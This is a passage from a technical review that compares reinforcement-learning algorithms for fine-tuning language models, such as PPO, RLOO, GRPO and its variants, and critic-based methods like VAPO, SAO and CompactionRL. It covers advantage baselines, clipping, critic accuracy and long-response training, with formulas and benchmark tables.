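| REINFORCE++ with baseline, if the batch also has a group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.60 | −0.53 |

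The standard deviation here is 0.43. Some programs divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when computing it, which makes GRPO's advantages 1.5 and −0.5.

RLOO leaves out a response's own reward so that the baseline doesn't depend on the tokens it is used to judge. The gradient therefore stays correct on average. A plain group mean breaks this rule, but as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, point out, the only effect is a constant factor:

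$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\right)$$

With four responses the factor is 3/4, so RLOO's advantages of 1 and −0.33 become 0.75 and −0.25. A slightly higher learning rate would make up for the smaller values. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* likewise describes the two advantage calculations as almost identical in modern programs.

With two responses per prompt, RLOO resembles a preference loss such as DPO. It raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, but the size of the update depends on the difference between their rewards, and both responses are sampled from the current policy.

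### Groups with equal rewards

When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, this happens in 81% of groups of four, 66% of groups of eight and 4% of groups of 64.

Nearly equal rewards cause a different problem in GRPO. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation magnifies the tiny difference. With a learned reward model, a gap of 0.01 may be noise, yet the policy learns as much from it as from a real success. The advantage can never exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 1.73 for a group of four, so it doesn't explode as Hu and colleagues warn. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead keeps a small gap in one group small.

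REINFORCE++ can also sample a single response per prompt and compare its reward with the batch average. A prompt whose responses would all earn the same reward can then still contribute to training. But because the baseline is the same for every prompt, a mediocre answer to an easy question can get a positive advantage, and a good attempt at a hard one can get a negative one. These errors average out over many samples, but they make the updates noisier.

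### The argument that RLHF doesn't need PPO's machinery

The best-known case against PPO comes from Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*. They argue that PPO solves problems that robots and games have but that fine-tuning a language model mostly doesn't. The argument has four premises:

1. The policy starts out strong, because it has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.
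2. Its gradients are therefore less noisy than in classic control tasks, so it isn't worth accepting bias to reduce the noise.
3. The policy changes slowly between batches, so clipping rarely acts.
4. The reward arrives only at the end, so the whole response can count as a single action.

For the first premise, Ahmadian and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of a fine-tuned Llama model. After the first token of a response, the model put about 60% of the probability on a single token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for language, but Ahmadian's team notes that those experiments started from random or weak models. Still, many responses remain possible even when the model strongly prefers one token at each step. If the top token always had a probability of 60%, the single most likely 50-token response would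 have a probability below one in a hundred billion.

The evidence for the second premise is indirect. They trained Llama 7B with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and varied $\lambda$, the setting that controls how much GAE relies on the critic. Reward was highest with $\lambda$ at 1 and fell steadily as $\lambda$ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so noise evidently did less harm than the critic's bias. But PPO with $\lambda$ at 1 still subtracts the critic's forecast from the final reward, so the result is evidence against using the critic's forecasts in place of real rewards, not against having a critic.

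Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward. These experiments took only two gradient steps per batch, which keeps the probability ratios close to 1. Li and colleagues saw instability with 2 to 16 steps per batch, which suggests that whether clipping is needed depends on how much developers reuse their samples.

The fourth premise is correct about the reward but omits that a reward given at the end can still depend mostly on a few tokens. A method that treats the response as one action can't identify those tokens.

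To test the whole argument, they trained Pythia 6.9B to summarise posts, and both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B on dialogue. GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers from the datasets. The scores are win rates in per cent:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| "Vanilla" policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
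| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RAFT is a form of rejection sampling. RLOO with two responses beat RAFT with four on two of the three tests, presumably because RLOO also learns from the responses that RAFT throws away.

The first three rows separate the effects of PPO's parts. The "vanilla" version, which sets $\lambda$ to 1 and drops clipping and the probability ratio but keeps a trained baseline, gained 3 to 20 points. Replacing the trained baseline with a running average of past rewards, and treating the response as one action, gained another 0.3 to 3 points. Using four responses per prompt then added 6 to 9. The step that removed the critic did no harm in these tests, but it gained the least of the three.

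The largest gap probably reflects one poor PPO run more than PPO itself. On the Llama dialogue test, where GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for four-response RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Xu and colleagues trained a similar model on the same dialogue data, and their tuned PPO beat DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO. They didn't study over-optimisation or check GPT-4's judgments against people's.

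### What GRPO keeps from PPO

RLOO, as they used it, drops PPO's ratio and clipping. GRPO keeps both. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives this objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ c_{i,t}\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,k_3\Big\}\right]$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ after clipping to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The expression inside the minimum is the same as PPO's, except that the group advantage $\hat A_i$ replaces the GAE advantage. The KL penalty is part of the loss rather than the reward, and many later versions omit it.

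| Part of PPO | RLOO (Ahmadian and colleagues) | GRPO (*DeepSeekMath*) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic and GAE | Removed | Removed |
| Probability ratio and clipping | Removed | Kept |
| KL penalty | Kept, in the reward | Kept, in the loss |
| Reward model | Kept | Kept |

Developers who report replacing PPO with GRPO have often removed only PPO's critic. Hu and colleagues similarly describe their grouped version of REINFORCE++ as PPO with no critic, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set to 1, and a normalised baseline.

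GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but it never took effect in *DeepSeekMath* because the team made only one update after each round of sampling. They sampled 64 responses to each question, and their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Clipping did matter in later work. The contributor notes of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, credit a "large PPO clipping strategy" with improving GRPO.

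Group baselines also suit learned reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so a reward model may score every answer to one prompt two points too high without increasing its training loss. Subtracting the group mean removes this offset, whereas a critic would have to learn to predict it.

### Repairs to GRPO

GRPO's users soon found problems in its formula. Venkatraman and colleagues write the update for this whole family of methods in one form, which shows where each repair fits:

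$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\,\hat A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

$N$ sets how the update averages over tokens, $\hat A_{i,t}$ is the advantage, and $w_{i,t}$ is a weight determined by the ratio and clipping.

| Method | Averaging | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Divides by a constant, not by each response's length | No division by the standard deviation | As in GRPO |
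| DAPO | Every token in the group counts equally | As in GRPO, but skips groups with equal rewards | Higher upper clipping limit |
| GSPO | As in GRPO | As in GRPO | One ratio for the whole response |
| CISPO | Every token in the group counts equally | As in GRPO | Caps the ratio but keeps the gradient |

GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token in a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, while shorter correct answers are rewarded more per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, suggests that this bias may explain part of the growth in response length that DeepSeek saw during training. It also found the same division in several open-source PPO implementations,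 so the bias isn't specific to critic-free methods.

Wrong answers seem to drive the effect. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model fine-tuned on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than one fine-tuned only on correct ones. The bias doesn't affect every conclusion, though. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on successes alone with training on failures alone, and found the same pattern after switching to the corrected formula.

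**Difficulty.** Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. For a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

| Success rate | Advantage of a correct answer, GRPO | Same, Dr. GRPO | Average push on the log-odds of success, GRPO | Same, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
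| 1% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The average size of GRPO's advantages is largest on questions the model answers correctly half the time, and it shrinks more slowly than Dr. GRPO's as questions get easier or harder. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes very easy and very hard questions as getting larger advantages than questions with even odds, which is true of the rare response in a group but not of the average.

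Whether this counts as a bias depends on the goal. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the average success rate. With large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. By that measure, going from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%, which a developer who mostly wants progress on hard problems might prefer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) distinguishes the three methods by how they handle this standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO filters out the groups where it is zero.

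**Clipping of rare tokens.** PPO limits how much an update can raise a token's probability, in proportion to that probability. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token sampled at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while one sampled at 0.9 can rise to 1. PPO therefore reinforces useful but unlikely steps slowly. DAPO sets the lower and upper limits separately, so an upper limit of 0.3, for example, would let the rare token reach 0.013. *AgentMath* (2025) adopts this change to help low-probability tokens, which it describes as critical for complex reasoning.

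DAPO's other main change, dynamic sampling, skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains with DAPO, requires the number of correct answers to be above 0 and below the group size, $K$. Every group left in the batch then provides a learning signal, but the policy still has to generate the discarded groups. On questions with a 90% success rate, it would generate about 1.8 groups of eight answers for each one it kept.

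**Ratios for whole responses.** Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the token ratios with a single one:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a four-token response has ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 and a positive advantage. GRPO with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 would clip the first token. The geometric mean is 1.02, so GSPO with the same limits would keep all four. GSPO corrects for an out-of-date policy at the level of the whole response because the reward also applies to the whole response. Without the root, the product would grow quickly with length. For example, 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.001 would give 2.7. In practice, GSPO needs much tighter limits than GRPO because the average varies far less than individual ratios.

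**Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens.** MiniMax's CISPO keeps token-level ratios but changes what happens when a ratio exceeds the clipping limit. If a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.5, PPO's clipping removes its gradient. CISPO caps the ratio, for example at 1.2, and treats it as a fixed weight, so the token still contributes to the update. The cap stops large ratios from dominating an update, but unlike PPO's clipping, it doesn't try to stop a token's probability from rising further.

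All three changes to the ratio matter only when developers take several gradient steps per batch or train on responses from an older policy, because otherwise the ratios stay at 1.

### Direct comparisons with PPO

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on the MATH dataset, using a 16-billion-parameter model that activates 2.4 billion parameters per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, but nearly matched it with $\lambda$ at 1.

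The choice of $\lambda$ matters so much because responses are long. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the last step of a response has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier. Most tokens' advantages then depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions. With $\lambda$ at 1, PPO differs from GRPO mainly in the baseline. Comparing GRPO with PPO at its default settings is therefore largely a test of $\lambda$, which agrees with what Ahmadian and colleagues found on dialogue.

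DeepSeek's team chose GRPO because it reached this level without tuning $\lambda$ or storing a second large network in memory. These are good practical reasons, but they don't show that group averages give better models.

Other comparisons are also close:

- Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Average accuracy was 21.9% with PPO, 22.6% with GRPO and 24.1% with their own REINFORCE++ with baseline.
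- Venkatraman and colleagues compared a group mean with an ordinary critic at $\lambda = 1$ on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic gave higher rewards on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, with eight responses per prompt, and slightly lower ones on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. They ran two or three seeds per task.

The critic-free methods also score close to one another. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, Hu and colleagues measured 46.8 for GRPO, 46.7 for REINFORCE++, 45.1 for ReMax and 44.6 for RLOO. REINFORCE++ used one response per prompt and GRPO used four, so groups brought little benefit on this benchmark. GRPO's KL divergence also rose faster, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model.

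The REINFORCE++ paper reports a much larger gap when training on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95.0% on those problems, but on the next year's problems it scored 0% with one attempt and 0.4% with sixteen. REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% on the training problems, then 2.5% with one attempt and 40.0% with sixteen on the new ones. The paper attributes the gap to GRPO's normalisation within groups, but 30 problems is an extreme test. After training on the much larger MATH dataset, the two methods were within about two points of each other on all three benchmarks. The paper also cites ScaleRL, a study that used 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch normalisation only "slightly superior" to GRPO's.

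### What the groups cost

More responses per prompt need not mean more responses in total. A batch of 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 prompts once or 16 prompts 64 times each, so with a fixed budget the price of large groups is less variety. The baseline itself doesn't need many responses. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, RLOO's advantages have variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

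compared with $\sigma^2$ if the expected reward for the prompt were known exactly. The excess is 100% with two responses, 33% with four, 14% with eight and under 2% with 64. Beyond about eight, the main benefit of a larger group is a better chance of finding a rare success or failure.

The policy must also be able to try the same prompt repeatedly, which is easy for a mathematics problem but harder when a live user gives the feedback. Hu and colleagues recommend their one-response version for this kind of online sampling.

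Averaging over a group also adds waiting, because the baseline depends on every response and none can be used until the slowest is finished. If one response in twenty is very long and lengths are independent, 34% of groups of eight and 96% of groups of 64 contain at least one very long response. When generation and training take turns, PPO also has to wait for the slowest response in the batch. But when they run at the same time, a critic lets training use each response as soon as it is finished. Venkatraman and colleagues note that with groups, finished responses wait for the others while the policy keeps changing, so they are more out of date when training reaches them.

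The last drawback is that every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces any mistakes in a successful response, as it did the coding agent's failed turn in the earlier example. This effect evens out over many responses, because mistakes appear more often in failures than in successes, but that takes more samples than a good token-by-token forecast would need. GRPO can use finer rewards if they exist. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that follow. This version brings back a trained network, but one that doesn't have to learn alongside the policy.

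A uniform signal also wastes computation. Hwang and Kim (*PS-PPO*, 2026) cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions at different points and had the model finish each partial solution 32 times. The success rate often settled well before the end, so the remaining tokens had little effect on the outcome, yet ordinary GRPO trains on all of them. Their method picks a random cut-off for each response and trains only on the tokens before it. To keep the gradient correct on average, it divides each token's contribution by its chance of being kept, so a token kept half the time counts double. This adds some noise, but they report accuracy comparable to other critic-free methods while using much less memory and computation in training.

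## When a trained critic is worth its cost

Unlike a group average, a critic forecasts the reward at every position, so it could give each token its own credit. It also supplies a baseline for a single response, so the policy doesn't have to generate several responses to the same prompt. Both benefits depend on accurate forecasts. A full-size critic also took 44% of the memory in the 70-billion-parameter example.

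How precisely a critic credits single tokens depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a solution has a 50% chance of being right until a slip cuts the chance to 10%, and the final answer is wrong. Using a group average of 0.5 as the baseline gives every token an advantage of −0.5. An accurate critic with $\lambda = 0$ gives the slip an advantage of −0.4 and the tokens before it 0. With $\lambda = 1$, it gives −0.5 to every token up to and including the slip, and −0.1 to the tokens just after it.

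So with $\lambda$ at 1, the critic can only make the updates less noisy; it doesn't single out the slip. Lower values can let it identify the slip from a single response, but they introduce the bias described earlier.

### Why critics fell out of favour

The most direct way to check a critic is to stop a response partway, have the policy finish it many times, and compare the success rate with the critic's prediction. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested critics this way in *VinePPO* (2025) and judged their predictions too unreliable. VinePPO drops the critic and uses the average outcome of such continuations as its value estimates.

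That assigns credit to each step more accurately, but it takes a lot of compute. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on 64 responses, sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points in every response, or at least 155,000 in total. Training could use fewer per point, but the policy would have to generate new ones for every batch.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues looked for the cause of the bad forecasts in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), the paper that introduced VC-PPO. They identified two faults that appear when PPO trains a model on long chains of reasoning:

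- The critic starts badly. A reward model learns to score only finished responses, so a critic that begins as a copy of one has had no training at earlier tokens.
- The reward fades. As in DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 leaves the advantages of early tokens almost entirely to the critic.

Each fault makes the other worse, because the critic's initial predictions are poor on the tokens that depend on it most.

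### Repairs for long responses

VC-PPO trains the critic before the policy starts to change, and it modifies GAE to use separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. With $\lambda$ at 1 for the critic, its training target at every position is the final reward for the response, so the reward signal doesn't weaken toward the start of the response. The policy can still use a lower value to reduce noise. VAPO, a 2025 follow-up by many of the same researchers, develops this approach.

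VAPO also adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

Later work uses an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which gives a $\lambda$ of 0.9933 for a 100-token response and 0.99993 for a 10,000-token one. In both cases, the last step has a weight of about 51% in the first token's advantage. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, that weight would be effectively zero at 10,000 tokens.

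Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project from 2025, used a simpler fix: it trained with plain PPO and set $\lambda$ to 1, which keeps the reward from fading however long the response is. This removes one of the two faults without adding anything to PPO, but the critic still has to learn to make useful predictions.

That can take a long time when the reward is a program and there is no reward model to copy. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues tracked how much of the variation in rewards their critic predicted:

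$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

A critic's predictions of reward can be scored by explained variance, where perfect predictions score 1 and a constant prediction scores 0. In one experiment, the critic started at −32, so the variance of its errors was 33 times that of the rewards. It reached about 0.55 after 800 steps of PPO on mathematics, which required a program to check about 560,000 responses.

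### What critics predict partway through a response

The same researchers measured how often this critic ranked a correct response above a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. After 256 tokens of each response, it scored 96%. Most of that accuracy came from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, which a group average also does. When they compared only attempts at the same problem, the critic started near 50% and rose to 84% after 4,096 tokens.

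Early in a response, then, this critic mainly replaces the group average, without the need to sample a group of responses. It adds information about the particular attempt only later.

A critic's forecasts can also provide rewards for unfinished responses. Li and colleagues trained a policy with a 4,096-token limit that cut off about half of its responses. Their method, reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), used the frozen critic's corrected pass-or-fail judgement as the reward, even for responses with no final answer. The resulting policy scored higher than one trained with ordinary PPO under the same limit, and training took 19% fewer GPU-hours, not counting those used to train the critic.

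Other measurements suggest that ordinary critics are poor at crediting single steps. Li, Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and compared the critic's forecasts with success rates estimated by sampling. The sampled rates often changed sharply between neighbouring points in a response, while the forecasts stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. The researchers call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its forecasts varied less within each response. In a simulated maze, a critic's forecasts also became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

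They offer two explanations. With $\lambda$ at 1 and a reward only at the end, every position in a response has the same training target, $R$. If $v_t$ is the forecast at position $t$, and $m$ and $\text{Var}(v)$ are the mean and variance of the forecasts within one response, the critic's average loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{average of } (v_t - R)^2 = (m - R)^2 + \text{Var}(v)$$

The second part penalises any variation among the forecasts within a response. For a successful response with forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. Three forecasts of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25.

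This can't be the full explanation, because over many responses the loss is lowest when each forecast equals the true success rate at that point, however sharply the rates change. The penalty can flatten forecasts only because training covers a limited number of responses, and long responses rarely repeat. The other explanation is that neighbouring positions share almost all their text, so they push the critic's weights in similar directions. Training on every position therefore tends to make their forecasts more alike.

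Their remedy, sparse PPO (SP³O), trains the critic at only three positions in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The policy still uses forecasts at every token. They compared it with PPO and GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks and six other reasoning benchmarks:

| Average accuracy | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
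| 4B model, other reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8B model, mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8B model, other reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

Ordinary PPO scored below GRPO in three of the four rows, even with $\lambda$ at 1. Sparse training put PPO ahead, but its gain over ordinary PPO on mathematics fell from 8 points with the smaller model to 2 with the larger one. At the larger size, GRPO still led by nearly 5 points on one of the seven mathematics benchmarks.

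It isn't clear why the remedy works. When the researchers chose the three positions at random, accuracy on mathematics was 36.6%, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. Three random positions in a long response are usually far apart, and they limit the variance penalty just as much, so under either explanation, accuracy should have improved at least somewhat. Covering the end of the response may matter more. Adding the position at 95% raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and greatly reduced repetition in the policy's text.

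### Better-informed, more talkative and smaller critics

Developers discard the critic after training, so they can give it information that the policy will never have, such as the correct answer. Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI call such a critic a privileged value function. Suppose the policy is solving a sudoku one cell at a time and puts a wrong digit in the third cell. An ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to detect the error, and might still forecast a 50% chance of success. A critic with the solved grid could forecast 5%. When the attempt fails, the later moves get an advantage of −0.05 instead of −0.5, so training doesn't penalise them heavily for the earlier mistake.

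The extra information given to the critic must not depend on the token it is evaluating. A reference answer meets this condition, and so do other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. The rest of the current response and its test result do not, because the baseline could then cancel the difference that the policy should learn from. If the condition holds and $\lambda$ is 1, the extra information changes only the noise in the gradient, not its average.

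They tested the idea on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Task | Extra information | Result during training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, one response per prompt | Correct answer | Higher reward than the ordinary critic, which levelled off earlier |
| Reasoning puzzles, eight responses | Correct answer | Small gain over the ordinary critic; both beat the group mean |
| Predicting program inputs and outputs, four responses | The other three responses and their rewards | Beat the group mean, which had beaten the ordinary critic |
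| Sudoku, four responses | Solved grid | Largest gain over the ordinary critic |

The improved critic performed best on all four tasks, though each result is based on two or three runs. On the program task, it needed the other responses in the group, so it lost the benefit of sampling only one response.

When a group is available, developers can also combine the two baselines. Another method from the same team, TETHER, uses a weight $w$ to mix the critic's forecast with the average reward of the other responses:

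$$b_t = w\,V(s_t) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

TETHER sets $w$ to the value that best predicts the final rewards, so a poor critic gets little weight. In the reported results, it improved on the ordinary critic and matched or beat the group mean.

A critic might also forecast better if it wrote out some reasoning first. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposed such generative critics, and Venkatraman and colleagues suggest a similar idea for future work. A generative critic needs more compute because it has to write new text for each position it judges, while an ordinary critic forecasts every position in one pass. At 20 positions and 200 tokens each, it would write 4,000 tokens, as many as a long response contains. The extra compute would therefore be worthwhile only if the critic saved a great many policy samples or judged only a few positions.

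Making the critic smaller can reduce its overhead, though the small critics in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, described earlier, saved memory but little time. Small critics look most promising for recognising hard problems, since the critic in *Unlocking the Critic* could do that from the first few hundred tokens. A critic probably needs more of the policy's own ability to judge a half-finished proof. The two studies connected with GLM-5.2, described below, started the critic from the same weights as the policy, so they provide no evidence about small critics.

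### Was the critic to blame for unstable training?

Instability was another reason for dropping critics. Li and colleagues argue that large, noisy policy updates caused the instability. Their PPO runs, described earlier, kept the critic and became stable once the updates were small.

Asynchronous training is a harder test because the policy is updated while it is still generating responses, so a long response may contain tokens from several versions of the policy. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on mathematics problems, which it could use Python to solve. VAPO, which has a critic, collapsed after about 90 steps, while GRPO, which has none, collapsed after about 160.

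They fixed both problems by changing the clipping. Their method, single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO), compares each token's current probability with the one recorded when the policy wrote it. If $\rho_t$ is that ratio, the token's gradient has the weight

$$f(\rho_t) = \begin{cases}\rho_t & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}} < \rho_t < 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

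For mathematics, the allowed range for the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling was 0.7 to 6. If a token has a positive advantage but its probability has halved since sampling, PPO would still push the probability back up, but SAO drops the token from the update because its ratio of 0.5 is below the range.

With this rule, both GRPO and SAO, which uses a critic, trained stably. This supports the view that outdated or oversized policy updates caused the collapses. But critics can also be unstable. Hou and colleagues found that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly because of its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

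### Learning from one response per prompt

As its name suggests, SAO samples a single response to each prompt and trains on it as soon as it is finished. This avoids the waiting that groups cause. Without a group, though, SAO depends on its critic, and Hou and colleagues made several changes to improve it:

- They trained the critic on a large amount of data before reinforcement learning began.
- They updated it twice for every policy update, so that its forecasts kept up with the changing policy.
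- They froze its attention layers and trained the others.
- They changed GAE to skip text that the policy didn't write, such as the output of a tool. The last token of one action connects directly to the first token of the next, so the critic doesn't have to forecast from partway through a tool's output.

Every batch contained 128 responses. SAO used 128 prompts with one response each, and GRPO used 16 prompts with eight each. The scores are accuracies in per cent on four sets of competition-level mathematics problems:

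| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ordinary clipping, before collapse | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO, SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from the clipping rule, which needs no critic. Replacing groups with single responses and a critic added about four points on each benchmark, and this gain appeared only after about 400 steps. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with the same clipping scored 27.0%, a difference of about 14 tasks out of 500.

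Two things changed between the last two rows, since SAO also saw eight times as many different prompts per batch. To test the critic separately, the researchers kept one response per prompt but replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for that prompt. They also undid some of their changes to the critic:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
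| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers trained too | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of past rewards, no critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

With one response per prompt, a good critic worked far better than an average of old rewards. But undoing either change to the critic put SAO behind GRPO with the same clipping on one of the two benchmarks. SAO's lead therefore depends on training the critic well. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up, treats SAO's need for extensive critic pretraining as the main problem to solve, because without that pretraining GAE starts from uncalibrated forecasts.

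The comparison also gave both methods the same number of responses, but not the same compute. In the earlier count, generating responses and training the policy take 4 units of arithmetic. The critic's forecasts and two updates add about 7 more, or slightly less with frozen attention layers. Running time should increase by a smaller proportion, because generation is slow relative to the arithmetic it requires, but SAO still has to keep a second large network in memory and train it.

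Learning from a single response per prompt matters most when the prompt can't be repeated. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task whose preferred style changed twice during training. SAO adapted to each change faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards from the previous style. One judge model supplied all the rewards, so real users would be a harder test.

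### Why GLM-5.2 went back to PPO

The most prominent model to return to a critic is GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters (40 billion active for each token) that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in June 2026. Z.ai's article *GLM-5.2* (2026) presents it as a model for long tasks, such as building large programs or doing automated research, with a context of one million tokens. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, it switched to PPO because the tasks had become so long that the team split each attempt into pieces, which it couldn't easily average.

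The division comes from context compaction, which Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *CompactionRL*. Z.ai used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and collects error messages until its context is nearly full. In their experiments, when fewer than 10,240 tokens remained, the policy wrote a summary of the work so far, then continued from the original instructions, the summary and usually the last two turns. It could do this up to three times per run.

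The agent loses whatever the summary omits, such as a file path or a failed command. The same agent scored from 49.0% to 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on which model wrote its summaries. CompactionRL therefore trains the agent to write summaries as well as to act, and rewards both based on whether the task finally succeeds.

This makes group comparisons awkward. One attempt at a task may finish in a single piece, while another produces four stretches of work and three summaries. Even when two attempts both reach a third piece, those pieces have little in common, because each agent has done different work and reads a different summary. SUPO, an earlier method based on GRPO, still compares the final rewards and gives every piece of an attempt the same advantage. But this ignores whether a piece began from a good summary or from one that left out the cause of a bug. A critic can account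 for that difference because it reads the context in which each piece began.

Compaction also lengthens the wait for a group to finish, because attempts with more pieces take longer. CompactionRL follows SAO in using one attempt per prompt. It starts the critic from the same model as the policy, trains the critic alone for 50 steps, then updates it twice for every policy update.

The critic doesn't solve every problem that the pieces create. If each piece counted equally in the loss, an attempt with seven pieces would count seven times as much as an attempt with one. CompactionRL gives every token equal weight instead. The program also handles each piece separately and puts the final reward at the end of each one, which makes success look closer to the early pieces than it was. To correct for this, CompactionRL shrinks the advantages in piece $s$ according to the number of trained tokens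 that come after it, $N_{>s}$:

$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,\hat A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

With $\gamma$ at 1, $\lambda$ at 0.99995 and 20,000 tokens remaining, the factor is 0.37. This only approximates GAE over the whole attempt, because an exact calculation would require processing the pieces in sequence.

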